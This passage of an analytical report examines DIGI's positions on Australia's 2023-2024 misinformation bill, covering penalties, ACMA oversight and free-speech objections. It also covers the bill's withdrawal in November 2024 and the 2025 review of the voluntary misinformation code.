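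DIGI asked the government to remove the power to make emergency standards, fearing that the ACMA could use them to encourage platforms to censor sensitive subjects when open debate mattered most. If the power stayed, DIGI wanted a definition of "exceptional and urgent" and an expiry date for each standard. The government kept the power, and in 2024 DIGI was still asking for a better definition and an expiry date. The expiry date would have been a small concession, since a rule justified by an emergency should not need to outlast it.

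In the 2023 draft, codes and standards could deal with electoral and referendum content only to counter disinformation, the principle DIGI wanted applied everywhere. They could not cover political material that carried the authorisation details required by electoral law.

### Penalties

DIGI told the government that a company that breached a code or standard would face a maximum penalty of 10,000 penalty units or 2% of global turnover, whichever was greater. This was correct for codes, but the 2023 draft set the maximum for breaching a standard at 25,000 penalty units or 5% of turnover. DIGI weakened its own case by understating the heaviest penalty.

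DIGI proposed a cap of 10,000 penalty units, available only for systemic breaches of standards on disinformation. Lesser breaches would attract smaller fines, comparable to those for broadcasters. For a hypothetical company with A$10 billion in global turnover, the maximums would have been:

| Breach | Maximum under the rule | Amount for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Registered code, 2023 draft | 10,000 units or 2% of turnover | A$200 million |
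| Standard, 2023 draft | 25,000 units or 5% of turnover | A$500 million |
| Systemic breach of a disinformation standard, DIGI's proposal | 10,000 units | A$2.75 million |

The company would earn A$2.75 million in about two and a half hours. A penalty at DIGI's cap would have mattered to a small platform but very little to most of DIGI's founding companies. Under the draft, the percentage-based penalties exceeded the fixed ones once turnover, including the worldwide sales of related companies, passed A$137.5 million.

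DIGI objected to the government's guidance note comparing the penalties to those in a 2019 law on sharing abhorrent violent material, because that material is seriously illegal and most misinformation is lawful. That difference is a good reason to reserve large penalties for serious and repeated failures, but a poor reason to ignore a company's size. The amounts were also maximums, and a court would set the actual penalty. The ACMA could begin with a warning, a direction or an infringement notice. For a company that breached a code or standard, the 2023 draft limited infringement notices to 60 penalty units (A$16,500).

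The 2024 bill kept penalties tied to turnover, and DIGI repeated its request for penalties like those in broadcasting law. The Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney thought the enforcement scheme "well-designed" and an improvement on other parts of that law. DIGI had also asked the government to make the mass marketing or sale of disinformation campaigns a crime, because the bill held platforms responsible but not the people who organised such campaigns for profit. The 2024 bill contained no criminal penalties.

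### Checks on the ACMA

DIGI asked for the ACMA's rules and standards to be subject to disallowance, which would let either house of parliament cancel them. The 2024 bill provided for this, though the 2023 draft had already made both legislative instruments, which parliament can ordinarily disallow. The more important change was that codes approved by the ACMA also became disallowable, so senators could have rejected a code that DIGI had written and the ACMA had approved.

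DIGI asked for a review after 12 months to examine the law's effects on free speech, privacy and other human rights. The government only partly met this request. The 2024 bill provided for a review of its operation every three years, along with an annual report by the ACMA on how it had used its powers. A review after 12 months might have been too early to judge codes, which could still have been in development. Three years was rather late for a first review of emergency standards and demands for information.

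DIGI had also wanted the ACMA to publish the evidence and reasons for its decisions on codes and standards. In 2024 Google was still asking for the ACMA to publish its grounds for requesting a code, rejecting one or making a standard. Publishing reasons would have helped the public as much as the platforms, because the ACMA would have had wide discretion over when to act.

### Whether industry should write the rules

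The ACMA based its case for the powers largely on its experience with the Code. It told the Senate inquiry that its 2021 recommendations were "more urgent than ever" and that the bill would let it collect information from companies that had never signed the Code. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Online misinformation and disinformation reform* (2024) compares the powers in the 2023 draft with keeping only the voluntary Code, and also treats the Code's voluntary nature as a limit on its effectiveness. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, said "we don't really know" whether platforms' misinformation policies work.

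DIGI replied that a voluntary code can adapt to new threats faster than legislation or a registered code. The Code's history only modestly supports this claim. DIGI took about 18 months to change the harm test after the ACMA criticised it, and the industry still had no performance indicators in 2024.

Some groups thought the bill relied too much on industry. Reset.Tech Australia's *Misinformation and disinformation will not be combatted with industry codes* supported stronger powers but called the process for writing codes "ineffective and hostile". The group wanted the ACMA to be able to bypass codes and set a standard immediately. Reset.Tech based this partly on its own experiments in 2023, which it said had revealed severe shortcomings under the Code. Such tests are better evidence for a standard than gaps in platforms' reports, because they examine how platforms handle misinformation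 rather than what platforms disclose about it.

The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network cited the telecommunications industry's consumer code as an example of how industry codes can lead to weak compliance and lower trust. It wanted the ACMA to be required to publish what platforms did in response to misinformation codes, and it wanted users to be able to complain to an independent body.

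The Human Rights Law Centre's *Submission to Inquiry into the Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation)* (2024) went further and predicted that the bill's self-regulation measures would be ineffective. It recommended a legislated duty of care, which platforms would owe to all their users and which would require them to take care to prevent harm.

The ACMA could have rejected, enforced and eventually replaced the codes, so "self-regulation" is not quite the right name for them. But platforms would still have written the first version, and the ACMA would have had to judge it using information that came mostly from them. A duty of care would have applied without waiting for an association to write a code, but the ACMA or the courts would have had to work out what reasonable care means for content that is false but lawful. DIGI and the government had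 been arguing about the same problem in the bill's definitions.

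## The free expression dispute, the bill's withdrawal and what became of the code

Much of the opposition to the 2024 bill concerned who would decide what was false, since someone had to do so before the ACMA or a platform could act on misinformation. The government maintained that no official would rule on individual posts because the bill regulated platforms' systems and processes.

### Whether the ACMA would have to judge truth

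DIGI wanted the bill itself to make it "exceedingly clear" that the ACMA could not regulate individual posts, for instance by taking one down, or obtain content that was not public. The government had given a similar assurance in its 2023 guidance note. DIGI also argued that the ACMA would have to judge what was true in order to judge platforms' systems.

The minister's department answered that the ACMA would have no general power to take down content. A regulator can also check much about a platform without judging any post, such as whether users can report false content and how quickly the platform responds. The Code's complaints committee removed X over a missing reporting tool, without having to decide whether anything on X was true.

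DIGI's argument is stronger on the harder question of whether a platform's measures work. Under the 2023 draft, the ACMA could replace a code that failed to protect the community adequately. To show such a failure, it would probably have needed an estimate of how much misinformation platforms had missed. If it had accepted the platforms' own counts, a company with a very narrow misinformation policy would have appeared to have the least misinformation. If it had instead had someone check a sample of posts, a government agency would have held a view about which of them were false. Nobody would have had to delete those posts, but the agency's view could have influenced the next code or standard.

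Constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey raised a different difficulty in 2024. The bill covered information that was "reasonably verifiable" as false, which Twomey thought an ordinary reader would take to mean things people can prove, such as whether a celebrity endorsed the business in a scam advertisement. But the government had written in the explanatory memorandum that information included "opinions, claims, commentary and invective". Twomey told the inquiry that nobody can prove an opinion false, as the Nationals senators recorded in their comments on the bill. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but the High Court has held that the constitution implies a freedom to communicate about politics and government. Twomey said a law that reached opinions during an election would be "slap-bang into political communication", and expected it to fail on that ground.

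A court would have started from the words of the bill and might well have decided that a pure opinion cannot be verified. But platforms would have had to write their moderation rules before any court ruled, with the memorandum as a guide. Twomey, who explains constitutional issues on YouTube, could not tell whether the exclusion for academic material covered those videos, and a content moderator would have found it about as hard to decide.

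According to the memorandum, platforms or the ACMA could check facts themselves, pay someone else to do it or consult experts. Twomey warned that fact-checkers often misunderstand the experts they consult. Nick Coatsworth, a doctor who gave evidence on public health, said it was "simply not conceivable" that officials could set an uncontested threshold for verifiable falsehood in that field. He overstated the problem, since some health claims, like the bleach cure in the government's own example, are false by any reasonable standard. But his objection is fair for the early months of an epidemic, when experts disagree.

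The Victorian Bar, which represents the state's barristers, objected to the list of factors for deciding whether harm was likely. Because the list included a post's author and purpose, the Bar expected value judgements about "favoured and disfavoured" authors, with no express duty to weigh freedom of expression against those judgements. The ACMA had to be satisfied that a code went no further than reasonably necessary before approving it, but moderators did not have to apply that test when deciding whether a post met the definition.

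### Whether platforms would remove too much

The Bar thought platforms would in practice hold the power to censor, and might label posts wrongly, perhaps for ideological reasons. DIGI argued that the bill gave companies a financial reason to remove lawful posts. A company that did too little about misinformation risked a penalty tied to its global turnover, while one that removed a lawful post mostly risked annoying the person who wrote it. If the legal test was also vague, removing anything doubtful would be the cheapest policy.

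Two parliamentary committees that scrutinise bills for their effects on rights raised the same risk in 2024. So did Dave Sharma, a Liberal member of the inquiry, in *Senator Sharma's Additional Comments*. Google told the inquiry that the bill lacked the "requisite certainty" for companies to comply without removing content unintentionally.

A platform would not normally have been penalised for one wrong decision, because the large penalties were for breaching a code or standard. This weakens the free expression argument as it applies to a single disputed post. But large platforms moderate in bulk, often with software that scores posts, and the company chooses the score at which a post is removed or made less visible. The threat of a penalty would push a cautious company to lower that score, and the extra posts it caught would tend to be ones about which reasonable people disagree.

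The government planned some protection against this by listing complaint and dispute procedures among the bill's enforceable rules, so that users could challenge moderation decisions. These procedures would have helped people who knew that a platform had acted against them, but someone whose post reached fewer readers as a result might never have found out.

Platforms already removed content under their own misinformation policies, and outsiders could see little of how they chose what to remove. TikTok, for example, gave no breakdown of the videos it removed in Australia for misinformation in 2023. Private censorship therefore already existed in Australia, but the bill could have increased it, because a company that removes thousands of videos by choice might remove many more under threat of a fine. The secrecy is mainly a reason to make platforms disclose what they do, which DIGI accepted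 in principle.

Platforms' existing role also weakens DIGI's complaint that the bill would make them the arbiters of truth. DIGI had good reasons to object to the legal definition and penalties the bill would have added, but platforms were already uncomfortable with judging truth.

### How other critics differed from DIGI

The Nationals, the smaller party in the conservative Coalition, quoted DIGI's evidence several times, including its view that harm to the economy was a "highly speculative" category that other laws already covered. They also relied on the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, which feared that the bill could apply to arguments about interest rates because they can damage confidence in financial markets. The bill would not have covered most such arguments, since it required a verifiable falsehood and imminent harm to the Australian economy. It would more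 likely have applied to a false report that a major bank had run out of cash.

In the institute's polling, 49 per cent of respondents thought the answer to misinformation was more debate or more freedom of speech. The minister, Michelle Rowland, said 80 per cent of Australians wanted action. Both figures could be right, because people who want action may not want the kind the bill proposed.

DIGI and the Coalition wanted different outcomes. In 2023 DIGI supported a law to strengthen the ACMA's oversight of the Code, but Sharma wrote that "no bill like it should be introduced again". Nine Entertainment, a large media company, also told the inquiry that the bill was censorship and should not pass, although the bill excluded professional news.

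The Australian Christian Lobby called the bill's definition of serious harm "limitless". Christian Daily International's *Australian government withdraws controversial misinformation bill, 'no pathway to legislate this proposal'* describes the group's fear that the law would silence critics of abortion and "trans ideology". The bill excluded content that people reasonably spread for a religious purpose, but it listed vilification on the basis of gender identity as a serious harm. A sermon would probably have been safe, while a campaign post that made the same arguments without mentioning religion would have had less protection, but only if it contained a verifiable falsehood.

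The Australian Human Rights Commission opposed passing the bill in its current form. Its commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, warned of "the inherent dangers in allowing any one body", whether an agency or a platform, to decide without strong safeguards what was misinformation. She was also concerned that loose definitions could lead to censorship of people who criticise large companies' environmental or human rights policies.

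Other critics thought the bill required too little of platforms. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024) welcomed efforts to reduce misinformation but objected that they treated symptoms rather than the cause, which it saw as business models that put engagement and ratings first. Comms Declare wanted the government to bypass industry codes and set a standard immediately, whereas DIGI had asked for more time. The Human Rights Law Centre preferred a duty of care. It also wanted the bill to be better grounded in human rights law, and its witness, David Mejia-Canales, agreed that some definitions could be tighter.

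The Australian Greens agreed with DIGI that the bill gave too little priority to deliberate mass campaigns over posts that people share with friends. But they did not want companies "controlled by the likes of Elon Musk" to decide what counted as misinformation, and they wanted a digital duty of care and European-style rules on algorithms. They also criticised the bill's exclusion of news, pointing out that YouTube had suspended Sky News for disinformation while the ACMA could not act on the same content on television. DIGI had also raised misinformation in the news, but had asked only for the media's own codes to deal with it.

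The independent senator David Pocock blamed algorithms that feed on outrage and polarisation, and thought the bill created an unnecessary risk to free speech. Pocock recommended four things:

- rejecting the bill;
- giving researchers access to platforms' data by law;
- making platforms remove bots that impersonate humans and label legitimate ones;
- teaching media literacy in schools and the wider community.

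DIGI had also asked for more media literacy, but the rule on bots would have been a new obligation for its members. The Human Rights Law Centre and the Institute of Public Affairs, which agreed on little else about the bill, both told Pocock that bots have no right to free speech. A rule against impersonation would also have avoided the argument about what is true, and could have applied to the Green Cicada accounts on X even when they posted nothing false. Platforms would still have had to tell bots from people and would sometimes have got it wrong.

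Pocock complained that the government had first called researcher access to data unconstitutional and then moved an amendment allowing it in limited circumstances. Pocock wanted access to all types of platform data. Alice Dawkins of Reset Tech Australia told the inquiry that the data available to European researchers, though imperfect, would allow larger samples and more credible estimates of fake activity in Australia.

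### How the bill ended

The Senate referred the bill to its Environment and Communications Legislation Committee on 19 September 2024, and submissions closed on 30 September, after seven business days. The committee received more than 28,000. Many were form emails, but over 8,000 came from individuals, and the committee had published only 105 by 22 November. The Nationals said this had "gagged" people who were worried about the bill. The committee refused to extend the deadline, but it agreed to consider late submissions and held three hearings, the minimum the Nationals had requested.

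The House of Representatives passed the bill by 78 votes to 57 on 7 November, as Christian Daily International reported, four days before the last of those hearings. Labor had no Senate majority and the Coalition opposed the bill, so Labor needed the Greens' votes. The Greens announced their opposition on 22 November, which made it impossible for the bill to pass, according to the party's *Greens call for Government to withdraw mis & disinformation Bill* (2024).

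On Sunday 24 November, Rowland announced that there was "no pathway to legislate this proposal through the Senate" and that the government would not proceed. Her letter on the withdrawal has the same date. JURIST's *Australia abandons legislation requiring social media companies to regulate misinformation* (2024) likewise attributes the decision to several parties' refusal to support the bill.

In the announcement, Rowland accused the Coalition of partisanship because, while in government, it had promised to legislate. The Coalition had indeed planned similar powers, but it had never defended these definitions. It could not have defeated the bill alone, but Labor also failed to persuade the Greens, who wanted tougher regulation of platforms than the bill offered.

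The committee's report was due on 25 November. Its only recommendation, in the Australian Senate's *List of recommendations* (2024), was that the government withdraw the bill and parliament immediately remove it from its list of business. By then the government had already decided to withdraw the bill, and the Greens welcomed that decision in their dissenting report.

### What the government proposed instead

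Rowland invited members of parliament to work on other measures and named three. The attorney-general had already secured stronger offences for sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. The special minister of state was pursuing a proposal to enforce truth in political advertising at elections, and the industry and science minister was working on regulating AI.

These would have replaced only part of the bill. The deepfake offences protect people from sexual abuse, and apply whether or not anyone believes the images. Rules on political advertising could cover some content that the bill's codes could not, since the 2023 draft had exempted properly authorised political material from codes and standards. AI regulation might eventually affect how people produce false content, but Rowland gave no details. None of the three obviously dealt with an ordinary user's false health claim,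 or gave the ACMA the power it had first requested in 2021 to demand records.

### The Code after the bill

The Code therefore continued as before. DIGI's *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) announced the signatories' new transparency reports on 5 June. DIGI emphasised investment in AI tools that proactively look for harmful content, new partnerships, and labels and safeguards for AI-generated content, especially during elections. The ACMA had earlier complained that Meta and TikTok gave no data on how well their labels worked, and adding more labels would not address that complaint.

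The ACMA continued to monitor the Code without new powers. Its *Fourth report on digital platforms' efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation* (August 2025) covers industry developments and the data that signatories reported. The regulator still depended on companies' willingness to join. On its web page *Online disinformation and misinformation*, it strongly encourages all digital companies to consider signing the Code.

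DIGI opened the Code's second review on 30 September 2025 and took submissions until 3 November. DIGI (2025) named eight signatories: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch. Legitimate, the AI company that had joined in 2024, was no longer listed. X had not returned, and Snap, Reddit and WeChat were still absent.

The discussion paper also dealt with the Code's governance and oversight, but its main question, as UTS (2025) explained in October, was whether to remove misinformation from the Code. That would return the Code to the scope of DIGI's first draft. It would also go further than DIGI's position on the bill, which had left misinformation to voluntary commitments, because it would remove those commitments too.

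Platforms could have kept their own misinformation policies after such a change, but they would no longer have promised to maintain or report on them. The public might have lost figures such as TikTok's count of videos removed for false medical claims. Those figures were poor, as the ACMA had often said, but outsiders would have known even less without them. The case for narrowing the Code is that platforms could concentrate on manipulation, which they can detect from behaviour, and stop making promises about truth that they struggle to keep.

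In their *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, Notley, Park and colleagues (2025) argued strongly against the change. They lead a publicly funded research project on using cultural institutions to teach media literacy. DIGI had recommended this kind of work over enforceable rules as a response to misinformation.

The Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney made a submission in the first week of November. UTS (2025) said the stakes had risen since the first review in 2022 because the bill's withdrawal had left the Code as the only instrument governing misinformation and disinformation in Australia.
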